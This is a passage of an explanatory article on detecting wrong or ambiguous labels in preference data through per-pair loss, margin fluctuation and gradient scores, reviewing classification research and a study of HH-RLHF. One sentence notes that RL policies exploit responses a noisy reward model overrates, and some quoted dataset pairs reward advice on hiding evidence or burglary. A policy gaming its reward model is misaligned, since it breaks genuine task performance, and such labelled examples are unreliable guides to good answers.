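# Detecting noisy preference pairs from loss fluctuation and gradient behaviour during training

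## What is a preference pair, and what can be wrong with its label?

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use large collections of these pairs to align language models, which means steering a model that already writes fluent text towards answers people find helpful and safe. Many labels are wrong, and many others carry little information because the two responses are about equally good. Rereading hundreds of thousands of pairs by hand is expensive, so researchers look for signs of a bad pair while a model trains on it. These signs are a high loss (a large training error), a loss that swings from one pass over the data to the next, and an irregular gradient. The gradient is the change that a pair would make to the model, and an irregular one is unusually large, unstable, or opposed to the gradients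 of other pairs.

Many of the labels come from annotators, who are paid to compare responses, and the rest come from other AI models. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open language models, describes a typical procedure. The annotator writes a prompt, reads two responses sampled from two variants of the model, and must pick one. They also grade how strongly they prefer it, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons. But according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically hold only the prompt, the responses and the choice. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that the major public datasets have either one annotator per pair or a single consensus label, so users cannot see whether a second person would have chosen differently.

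### From a label to a loss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the pairs first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The policy, meaning the language model that the developers want to align, then writes responses to many prompts and learns to write the kind that the reward model scores highly. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to labels:

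$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score for response $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin, $m$. A margin of 0 gives the chosen response a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, a margin of 2 gives it 88 per cent, and a margin of −2 gives it 12 per cent.

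Training adjusts the reward model so as to lower the per-pair loss, averaged over the dataset:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m)$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at a margin of 0, and 2.13 at a margin of −2. A negative margin means that the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label, and the loss then grows almost in proportion to the size of the margin. Pairs with wrong labels tend to end up with negative margins because the rest of the data trains the model toward the opposite ranking.

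Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs directly. Its margin compares the policy with a fixed reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before preference training:

$$m = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the policy near the reference. The loss is again $-\log\sigma(m)$. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, set $\beta$ to 0.5. If the policy then becomes twice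 as likely as the reference to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the margin is 0.69 and the loss is 0.41. Before the first training step, the policy and the reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and the same loss, 0.69.

### Four kinds of problem pair

Suppose the prompt is "How many legs does a spider have?", the two responses are "eight" and "six", and the dataset records "six" as the chosen one. This is a flipped pair, in which the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. The annotator may have clicked the wrong box or not been paying attention, or a script may have swapped two columns. Reversing the label fixes the pair completely.

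Suppose the prompt asks how to hard-boil an egg, and both responses recommend ten minutes in simmering water and then a cold bath, in slightly different words. This pair is ambiguous, but the annotator has to pick one response, so the label is close to random. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the true difference in quality is a margin of 0.2, annotators will pick the slightly worse response 45 per cent of the time. Even if we call those labels wrong, reversing them would teach a model almost nothing.

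A hard pair can look mislabelled even when its label is correct. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. One response is terse but correct, and the other is tidy and well commented but fails whenever the list has an even length. An annotator runs both and correctly chooses the terse one. A model that has learned to favour tidy code will rank the tidy one higher, possibly for a long time. Discarding the pair would remove the kind of example the model needs.

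Finally, a man asks whether he should tell his sister that he dislikes her fiancé. One response advises him to tell her, and the other advises him to keep quiet. Careful readers will disagree about which response is better, and each would probably make the same choice a week later, so this is genuine disagreement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a milder example, in which one user prefers a detailed answer and another finds it too verbose. Changing the label can't help in these cases, because either label misrepresents somebody's preference.

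Real pairs are not always so easy to classify. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) prints several from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of dialogues that the AI company Anthropic collected to train for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one, the user asks what "antisocial" means. The chosen response misunderstands the question and the rejected one explains the word, so the label looks flipped. In another, the user asks how to steal a neighbour's jewellery, and the chosen response gives advice on breaking in. That label is an error if the annotator was told to reward harmlessness, but not if the instruction was to reward whichever response did more of what the user asked.

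Much of the literature calls all of this "noise". Gao and colleagues define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, for instance the choice of a domain expert, which assumes that there is a single truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts both annotators' mistakes and their disagreements as label noise, and Zhang and colleagues count ambiguous pairs as noise along with those that seem to contradict human values. Calling a pair noisy because a model gets it wrong also counts hard pairs as noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does separate annotation errors from annotation disagreements, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that some annotators answer without holding any preference. But *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that lasting disagreement cannot in general be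 distinguished from random variation using anonymous either/or labels.

### How many labels are wrong?

Gao and colleagues collect published noise rates for open and company datasets, ranging from 15 to 42 per cent. Each rate measures how often one judge's choices differed from another's, not how often somebody checked a label and found it wrong.

The low end comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-4's votes with those of 58 people on answers to 80 questions. With ties excluded, GPT-4 and the humans disagreed on 15 per cent of votes, and the humans disagreed with each other on 19 per cent. When ties were included, disagreement among the humans rose to 37 per cent. Gao and colleagues list this 19 to 37 per cent as the noise of crowd workers, but the labellers were mostly graduate students whom Zheng and colleagues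 treated as experts. Their disagreements may reflect answers of similar quality or different tastes as well as mistakes. Even if every disagreement came from a mistake, the error rate would be lower than the disagreement rate. Two people who each err independently with probability $e$ on a two-way choice disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so 19 per cent disagreement implies an error rate of about 11 per cent for each.

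The high end has a similar origin. GPT-4 matched Meta's labels only 58.1 to 58.6 per cent of the time, as *Llama 2* reports, and the remainder became "noise" of 41 to 42 per cent. Meta's own reward models missed some 36 per cent of the test labels in their own domains, and here the report shows where the misses fell. On safety data, the model trained for safety agreed with 94.3 per cent of the labels that annotators had graded "significantly better", and with 55.3 per cent of those graded "negligibly better / unsure", barely more than a coin would. A good part of this noise is therefore ambiguity. (When Zhang and colleagues reprint the figures, they file Meta's under SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for which Gao and colleagues give 26.3 per cent.)

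The newer estimates by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, spread much wider:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | Humans | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | AI model | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and AI model | 1.44% |

They obtained these with Cleanlab, an open-source program built on a method from *Confident Learning* (2019). A model predicts each item's label, ideally without training on that item. Cleanlab compares the predictions with the recorded labels to estimate how many labels are wrong. It then flags that number of items, starting with those where the model gives the recorded label the lowest probability relative to the most likely alternative.

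The figures for SHP and HH-RLHF may count some correct labels as errors. Pan and colleagues train models to score responses one at a time, and their 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are about twice the dataset's 161,000 training pairs, so the program apparently checked each response separately. A decent response that lost to a better one can then look mislabelled. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF avoid this problem because they include ratings of individual responses. The gap between 4 and 39 per cent may therefore be due as much to the format of the labels as to the care of the annotators.

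A flagged label may still be correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had people check the labels that the same method flagged in image, text and audio datasets, and the checkers confirmed 51 per cent as errors on average. One false alarm was an unusual picture, taken from inside the cockpit, that was correctly labelled as an aeroplane. Pan and colleagues claim only that their flagged samples "potentially contain noisy preferences".

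Every estimate of label errors that relies on a model depends on which labels that model treats as errors. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a reward model that, after training on all of the human labels in HH-RLHF, contradicted 25 per cent of them. Such a model can learn a systematic error from the labels and so fail to count it, and a correct pair that it never managed to learn is counted as a mistake. Still, a policy trained after reversing those labels beat the starting model more often than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) estimates the share of flipped pairs by assuming that a model with the right preferences would give their labels a probability near zero. That assumption fits the spider example but not the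 boiled egg, where the right model gives either label a probability of about one half.

Asking a stronger AI model to recheck the labels doesn't settle which ones are wrong, because such models disagree with one another. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the label wrong in 18.4 per cent of randomly drawn HH-RLHF test pairs. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged all the pairs in the audit, which included suspect pairs as well as random ones. Any two of the three models agreed on only 60 to 68 per cent of the pairs, mainly because some applied a stricter standard than others before calling a label wrong. Gemini had confirmed 191 errors, but all three models agreed on only 38 of them.

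### What wrong labels cost

Whatever the true rate, a high one does damage. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation in which they trained one reward model on clean pairs and another on pairs of which 30 per cent had planted flips, labels that the researchers had reversed on purpose. Each reward model then guided the training of a policy, while a separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project stood in for a human expert and scored the policy's responses. Under the clean reward model those scores kept rising. Under the noisy one they fell in the later part of training, and the policy drifted further from its starting point. The policy from the clean reward model reached a win rate of 74.3 per cent on prompts about helpfulness, against 48.7 per cent for the other. (The rates sum to more than 100, so the two policies were not playing each other.)

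Gao and colleagues found that performance fell more gradually with DPO. Ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30 per cent, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 per cent. Even at 45 per cent, the trained policy beat its starting point more often than not. It made little difference whether the errors fell on pairs at random or mostly on close ones. The two experiments used different models, data and judges, so comparing them proves little. One likely reason for the harsher result with reinforcement learning is that it keeps searching for responses that the reward model overrates, and a reward model trained with 30 per cent of its labels reversed overrates more of them.

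## Why would a wrong label show up in the loss and the gradient?

A flipped pair tends to end up with a negative margin, because the model learns the opposite ranking from the rest of the data. The effect on the pair's loss and gradient follows from a few lines of algebra.

### What reversing a label does

The per-pair loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ is the same quantity as

$$\ell(m) = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

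Its gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters $\theta$ raises the loss fastest, and a training step goes the opposite way. By the chain rule the gradient is a product:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\, m$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta m$ is the gradient of the margin. For a reward model, it is the gradient of the chosen response's score minus the gradient of the rejected response's score. For DPO, it is $\beta$ times the same difference, with log-probabilities in place of scores. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight, between 0 and 1. It equals the probability that the model gives to the opposite label, so a pair that the model already confidently ranks as labelled barely changes the parameters.

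Now reverse the label. The chosen and rejected responses trade places, $m$ becomes $-m$, and the loss becomes

$$\log\left(1+e^{m}\right) = m + \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

Flipping the label adds exactly $m$ to the loss. In the spider example, if the model scores "eight" 2 points above "six" ($m = 2$), the flip raises the pair's loss from 0.13 to 2.13 and its weight from 0.12 to 0.88. The gradient becomes about seven times as long and points the opposite way, so a training step narrows the gap between "eight" and "six" instead of widening it.

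How much a wrong label changes the loss and the gradient's length therefore depends on how firmly the model ranks the pair. If the margin between two boiled-egg recipes is 0.2, swapping their labels changes the loss by only 0.2. At the first step of DPO every margin is 0, so reversing a label changes the gradient's direction but not its length or the loss. A wrong model can also produce the same loss and weight as a wrong label. If a model scores the tidy but faulty median function 2 points above the correct one, the correctly labelled pair has a loss of 2.13 and a weight of 0.88, the same as the spider example with its label flipped.

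Since $\sigma(m) = e^{-\ell}$, the gradient weight is always $1-e^{-\ell}$, so it provides no evidence beyond the loss. Any further information in the gradient must come from $\nabla_\theta m$, which a later section covers.

### Why a flipped pair also fluctuates more

Margins move a little from epoch to epoch (an epoch is one pass over the training data) because training on other pairs changes the same parameters. A small change in the margin changes the loss by roughly the weight times the size of that change. The table shows the effect of shifting the margin by 0.5. Its last column gives the change in $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label.

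| Pair | Margin | Loss | Weight | Change in loss | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Undecided model | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Flipped label | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

All three margins jitter by the same amount, yet the flipped pair's loss moves seven times as far as the correct pair's. Part of the apparent instability therefore comes from the high loss itself, and a method that flags pairs for having both a high average loss and a high standard deviation partly counts the same evidence twice. The jitter of the margin is independent evidence, and a researcher can record it directly. But it also has causes other than a wrong label. In DPO, the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments that the model writes one at a time), so it can vary more for long responses than for short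 ones.

The last column matters because some researchers track the probability and others track the loss. The spread of the probability is greatest for undecided pairs, and it is equal for correct and flipped pairs. A wrong label can therefore look unstable in one study and very stable in another, even though the model behaves identically in both.

A standard deviation over many epochs also picks up slow trends. For example, a flipped pair might have a margin of −2 in the first half of training and 2 in the second half, after the model has memorised the label. Its loss falls from 2.13 to 0.13 and has a standard deviation of 1.0, more than twice the effect of the jitter in the table. If the model learns a hard pair late, its loss changes in the same way.

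### The signal has a window

All this assumes that the model learns the right ranking from other pairs before it learns the wrong label. A simplified case shows why it usually does. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the labels are flipped at random, and the model has so far learned one pattern, which gives every pair the same margin $m$ in favour of the better response. The correctly labelled pairs pull this margin up with a total weight of $(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(-m)$, and the flipped ones pull it down with $\epsilon\,\sigma(m)$. With 20 per cent flips the two pulls start at 0.40 and 0.10, so the margin grows. As it grows, the correct pairs lose weight and the flipped pairs gain it, until they balance at

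$$m = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

The balance is at $m = 1.39$ when 20 per cent of the labels are flipped and at $m = 0.41$ when 40 per cent are. A flip adds exactly $m$ to the loss, so these values are also the gaps in loss between flipped and correct pairs. The gap shrinks as the share of flipped labels grows, which makes each one harder to detect.

A real model goes past this balance because each pair also has features that no other pair shares, such as an unusual name. A large model can use these features to fit that pair's label without affecting how it fits the others. This memorisation removes the evidence of a flipped label, because the pair's margin turns positive and its loss falls to the level of the other pairs.

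Evidence for this order comes from image classification. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network for one epoch from 100 random starting points. With real images, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. When they replaced the images with random noise, how often the network was right varied between examples about as much as chance would produce. Real examples are easy when they share a pattern with many others, and noise has no such patterns. Networks could still fit the noise perfectly, but the time they needed grew much faster with the number of examples than with real images, as one would expect if they had to learn each noise example separately.

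In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) gave random wrong labels to 40 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but later it predicted the wrong labels instead. They also proved that this happens in a simple linear classifier with two classes, whose loss has the same form as the preference loss. At first, all examples have similar weights in the gradient, so the average gradient follows the correctly labelled majority. As the classifier improves, the weights of correct examples shrink and those of wrong ones grow. The gradient then turns towards directions unrelated to the true difference between the classes, and with enough dimensions the classifier can use these to memorise every wrong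 label. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes the same two phases in deep networks.

These experiments mostly use labels that researchers scrambled at random, and human mistakes may be harder to catch. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that, on CIFAR images, networks memorise human errors more easily than the same number of synthetic ones. People tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures, so their mistakes share features that a network can learn. In preference data, a similar source of error might be annotators' habit of choosing the longer response. A model would learn this pattern early, so the wrong labels that result would not have a high loss.

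How long the window stays open in preference training depends on the data too. Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO and two related methods after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. In their model each prompt is a point on a sphere. The points form two clusters, and the better answer depends on which cluster the prompt belongs to. A concentration parameter $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are, $N$ is the number of training pairs, and each label is flipped with probability $\epsilon$. If the clusters also lie far enough apart, the chance of misranking a new pair stays close to zero as long as

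$$\epsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

The $O(\cdot)$ term is specified only up to a constant factor. It shrinks as the dataset grows, so the model can tolerate noise rates close to one half, but only with enough pairs in tight, well-separated clusters. The number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\epsilon)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so going from 20 to 40 per cent noise takes about nine times as many pairs. Near one half, errors rise roughly linearly until the model is guessing.

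Im and Li tested this on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using Anthropic's collections of statements about how an AI system might behave. They measured separation as the distance between the average internal representations of statements that match a behaviour and statements that don't. The separation was 18.3 for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy on the acausal trade statements held up to higher noise rates, while accuracy on the safety statements soon began to decline in nearly a straight line. Separation also depends on the model. On the safety statements, it was 3.3 for a smaller Llama and 7.2 for a version trained to follow instructions, and robustness to flipped labels increased with separation.

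The theorem concerns the ranking of new pairs, not detection. But a model that ranks new pairs correctly despite the flips should also give most flipped training pairs a negative margin, at least until it memorises them. Where the theorem predicts failure, a high loss is weak evidence of a wrong label, because the model's own ranking is unreliable. The theory also assumes that every prompt has the same two one-token answers, which is closer to classifying statements into two classes than to comparing two long replies. The language-model runs lasted two epochs, and such short runs are common in preference training. They leave less time for memorisation, but a standard deviation over epochs would be computed from only two values per pair.

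### Where the signals come from

Researchers in classification had tried nearly all of these signals before anyone applied them to preference pairs. How far their results carry over depends partly on the number of possible wrong labels. In CIFAR-10, a wrong label can be any of nine other classes, so even when half the labels are wrong at random, the right class is still nine times as common as any single wrong one. A preference pair has only one possible wrong label, so when 40 per cent of pairs are flipped, the right label outnumbers the wrong one by only 60 to 40.

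The simplest signal is the current loss. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) popularised small-loss selection, which keeps the examples with the lowest loss in each batch and ignores the rest. Because networks learn correct labels first, the method starts by using every example and drops more over the first ten epochs, until the share it drops equals the noise rate. It trains two networks together, and each selects the examples the other learns from, so that a network's selection mistakes don't feed straight back into it. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong at random, test accuracy rose from 49 per cent under ordinary training to 74 per cent. With 45 per cent wrong and each class's errors all going to one other class, which is closer to the preference case, it rose from 50 to 73 per cent.

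These figures show that the selected data are cleaner, but not how many of the wrong labels the method finds. Han and colleagues also gave the method the true noise rate. On handwritten digits with 45 per cent of the labels wrong, dropping half as many examples as there were errors cut accuracy from 88 to 67 per cent, and dropping one and a half times as many cut it to 69. Liu and colleagues object that the remaining examples tend to be easy and have small gradients, which slows learning and may give the network too little variety.

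Forgetting events measure how unstable an example's classification is, rather than the level of its loss. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count how often a network classifies an example correctly and then gets it wrong the next time it comes up. For a preference pair, this would be the margin falling from positive to negative. They changed 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and found that the mislabelled examples were forgotten most. The network either forgot each mislabelled example at least once or never learned it. With the original labels, about 31 per cent of the images were never forgotten.

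Forgetting counts from different random seeds had a correlation of 0.89, so the signal was not an accident of one run. But it is partly tied to the loss. Toneva and colleagues rank examples that the network never learns as if it had forgotten them infinitely often, so the top of the list includes examples whose loss stays high. Forgotten examples also tended to have large negative margins when the network got them wrong. Correctly labelled pictures with uncommon features, such as a truck against a brown background, were also among the most forgotten.

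In 2020 two groups proposed averages over all of training. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned a language model on text classification and recorded the probability it gave to each example's recorded label at the end of every epoch. The paper calls the mean of these probabilities confidence and their standard deviation variability. Flipping 1 per cent of the labels in WinoGrande, a dataset of pronoun puzzles with two possible answers each, moved the flipped items to low confidence and somewhat higher variability. A simple classifier using only confidence separated flipped from untouched items perfectly. One using only variability reached 70 per cent on the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught.

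That test was easy because the flips came from examples that were already easy for the model, and the test set held equal numbers of flipped and untouched items. Two of the researchers also relabelled a sample of the original data without seeing the recorded labels. In WinoGrande, 67 per cent of the flagged items were wrong or ambiguous, against 13 per cent of those not flagged. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76 and 4 per cent. So confidence can be used to find real problems, although this check counted errors and ambiguous items together.

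Swayamdipta and colleagues describe typical mislabelled items as having low confidence and low variability, which seems to contradict the idea that wrong labels fluctuate. Most of the discrepancy arises because, as the table above shows, the probability of a firmly contradicted label stays near zero while its loss changes a great deal. The items with high variability were those on which the model was undecided. A model trained on only the most variable third of WinoGrande scored 87.6 per cent on a related test from another source, against 86.0 per cent for one trained on the full dataset. Discarding examples because their probability fluctuates may therefore remove the most useful ones.

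Area under the margin uses the margin instead of the probability. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) subtract the highest score among the other classes from the score of the recorded class, and average the result over epochs. They explain that if someone labels a bird as a dog, the gradient from that image pushes the network towards "dog", while the gradients from the correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird". For most of training, the gradients from the correctly labelled birds outweigh the gradient from the mislabelled image, so that image's average margin is strongly negative. For preference pairs, the same statistic is the average of $m$.

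Using the average margin to flag wrong labels requires a cut-off, and zero is a poor choice. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, up to 40 per cent of correctly labelled images had a negative average when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. Pleiss and colleagues therefore move some examples into an extra class that no image belongs to, and flag anything whose average margin is as low as theirs. They also stop before the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), since networks memorise quickly after it. At high noise rates, at least 90 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong, and the method caught at least 90 per cent of the wrong labels. Results were weakest on CIFAR-100 and another many-class dataset when few labels were wrong. A preference pair has only two possible orders, so an extra class can't be added. Deliberately flipping some pairs could serve the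 same purpose, but some of those pairs would already be wrong, and flipping would correct them.

Gradient-based scores were originally developed to find examples a network can do without, rather than to detect wrong labels. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) introduced GraNd, the length of an example's gradient averaged over several training runs. They also introduced EL2N, an approximation that takes less compute, which is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label. Using EL2N scores computed a few epochs into training, they could discard the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, so a large gradient usually marked an example worth keeping. The very highest scores were an exception. When they trained on 40 per cent of the data, the best selection left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images,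 and more once they had randomised a tenth of the labels. The top-scoring images included mislabelled ones, but also objects seen from odd angles and unrepresentative members of a class.

For a preference pair, EL2N is $\sqrt2$ times the weight $\sigma(-m)$, so it adds no information beyond the loss. GraNd does add information, because the length of $\nabla_\theta m$ differs from pair to pair. In an early version of their paper, Paul and colleagues reported that GraNd was useful even before training began. They withdrew that result after *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) traced it to a software bug. In DPO, GraNd cannot detect flipped labels before training, because the margin is then 0 and swapping the label does not change the gradient's length.

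Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, take the gradient of a class score with respect to the image's pixels, not the network's parameters, and measure how much it varies between versions of the network saved during training. They call this measure Variance of Gradients, or VoG. After they shuffled 20 per cent of the labels, the average VoG of the shuffled examples differed from that of the rest. The difference was statistically significant, but a difference between group averages is far from enough to identify individual errors. The meaning of the score also reverses during training. The network classified high-VoG images best in the first three epochs and worst in the last three, so a threshold tuned at one stage could flag the wrong end of the ranking at another.

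*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) tested many such scores on text and tables, using simpler models than neural networks. The averaged margin (area under the margin) and a gradient-variance score did well. Forgetting counts did badly, possibly because simpler models don't forget in the same way or because the settings were poor. The survey also points out that choosing a threshold for any of these scores requires examples with trustworthy labels, and that it may be better to train on those examples directly. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) adds that detection depends crucially on the model that produces the scores. It proposes calibrating the model first, so that, for instance, labels it gives a probability of 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time.

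### Spikes in the loss of a whole run

Everything so far concerns the loss of a single pair, but developers usually watch the average loss of each batch, which can jump for reasons unrelated to labels. Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, trained a chatbot with DPO on 11,000 pairs and saw the loss jump to 33.7 at step 4,500 before it came down. They name the learning rate, the data and a momentary hardware fault as possible causes, but don't settle on one.

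Flipped labels are an unlikely explanation for a spike of that size. In a batch of 32 pairs with margins of 2, one flip raises the average loss by about 0.06. If 20 per cent of all labels are flipped, chance variation in the number of flips per batch gives the average loss a standard deviation of about 0.14. An average loss of 33.7 requires margins around −34. A flip produces such a margin only if the model had given the correct order a margin of 34. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 used in this run, that would mean the policy had moved very far from the reference. The loss at step 500 was already 4.95, seven times the 0.69 at which DPO starts. Both losses suggest an unstable run, perhaps with training steps that were too large.

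Such a disturbance raises the loss of many pairs at once, so each looks unstable in its own record. Subtracting the median loss of all pairs at the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) removes the shared part of the jump, but not the extra movement of pairs that started with a higher weight. The correction works only if the same checkpoint scores every pair, as in the end-of-epoch readings of Swayamdipta and colleagues. Toneva and colleagues instead recorded each example when its batch came up. This adds almost no computation, but it compares examples at different moments of training, so a spike makes whichever examples are in the batch at that moment look unstable.

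## What happens when loss is tracked pair by pair on real preference data?

In a paper released in May 2025 and revised in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the loss tracking used in the classification studies to preference pairs. They recorded how a reward model's loss on each HH-RLHF pair changed from epoch to epoch, sorted the pairs into three groups, and trained a policy from each group. They conclude that noisy preferences are hard to fit and cause "sharp training fluctuations and irregular gradient updates". Their measurements cover the loss and its fluctuations, but not the gradients.

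### What they recorded

The reward model trained for $T$ epochs, with the data reshuffled before each one. For every pair, Zhang and colleagues computed three numbers:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\ell_t-\mu)^2}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}[m_t>0]$$

Here $\ell_t$ and $m_t$ are the pair's loss and margin in epoch $t$, $\mu$ is the mean loss, and $s$ is the loss fluctuation. The paper calls $s$ a variance, but the formula is a standard deviation; both rank the pairs in the same order. The accuracy $a$ is the share of epochs in which the model's ranking of the two responses matched the label.

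All three numbers come from the same short list of losses. A margin is positive exactly when the loss is below 0.69, so the accuracy is just the fraction of losses below that value. If a pair already has a high mean loss, a low accuracy adds little evidence.

The list may be very short. Zhang and colleagues don't give $T$ for this analysis, but they normally train their reward models, built on the small open model Llama-3.2-3B, for two epochs. With two epochs, $s$ is half the difference between the two losses, and the accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

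The size of the dataset is also unclear. The analysis covers "approximately 17,000" dialogues, but the same paper lists 161,000 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs in HH-RLHF, about 170,000 in total. The smaller figure may be missing a zero, or the researchers may have used a tenth of the data. The size matters because networks memorise small datasets sooner.

### Three groups of pairs

Zhang and colleagues plotted every pair by these numbers. Most pairs had a low mean loss that fluctuated little, and the researchers call these "robust". They call pairs with a high loss and low accuracy "non-robust" and describe them as potentially difficult or noisy, so the category covers hard pairs as well as mislabelled ones. "Ambiguous" pairs have a strongly fluctuating loss and accuracy near chance. The definition requires only a fluctuating loss, so despite the name, the two responses need not be close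 in quality.

In one robust pair from the appendix, someone asks about a dog that barks in the middle of the night. The chosen response suggests soothing the dog with treats, play or white noise, and the rejected one suggests covering your ears until the dog gets bored.

In one non-robust pair, the user asks for a good place to hide evidence. The chosen response recommends a secure location that few people know about, and keeping the material in a form nobody would recognise as evidence. The rejected response declines and refers the user to a legal professional. As with the stolen jewellery, the label is wrong if the annotator's task was to reward harmlessness. The label is less clearly wrong in another non-robust pair, where a first-time cat owner asks what they need. The chosen response is only "What do you want to know?" The rejected one mentions food, warmth and safety, then asks about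 the owner's other animals, although the user has just said that this is their first cat. An annotator could reasonably have preferred the short question.

The examples of the high-fluctuation group are weaker. In one, a traveller asks for important phrases to learn in a foreign language. The chosen response lists more than twenty, including how to ask for the bathroom, while the rejected response discusses three English phrases and explains one of them wrongly. Most readers would probably agree with the annotator, so this pair looks correctly labelled and perhaps hard for the model, rather than close in quality. The other example compares two pizza recipes, but the chosen recipe as printed in the revision opens by congratulating the user on an engagement. That text seems to be left over from an example in the 2025 version, so readers can't judge the pair as the annotator saw it.

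Zhang and colleagues report that a manual inspection found "a number of" high-fluctuation pairs whose two responses people struggle to tell apart. They don't say how many, or how many such pairs the other groups contain. For *Dataset Cartography*, two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the recorded labels. Nobody did that here, so the groups are based on the loss and an informal reading of the pairs.

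### From groups to halves

To test what a model learns from each group, Zhang and colleagues divided the pairs more simply than the plot suggests. The half with the lowest mean loss became the robust set, the half with the highest mean loss became the non-robust set, and the half with the highest loss fluctuation became the ambiguous set. Every ambiguous pair therefore also belongs to one of the other two sets.

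These cuts are loose, because if most pairs are robust, as the plot indicates, the half with the highest losses must include some robust pairs. That half could also overlap heavily with the high-fluctuation half. If every margin fluctuated by the same amount, the highest losses would change most, and the non-robust and ambiguous halves would be nearly the same set.

They differ because some margins travel further than others. Suppose a reward model trains for two epochs, and its margins on five pairs are as follows:

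| Pair | Margins | Mean loss | Fluctuation | Accuracy |
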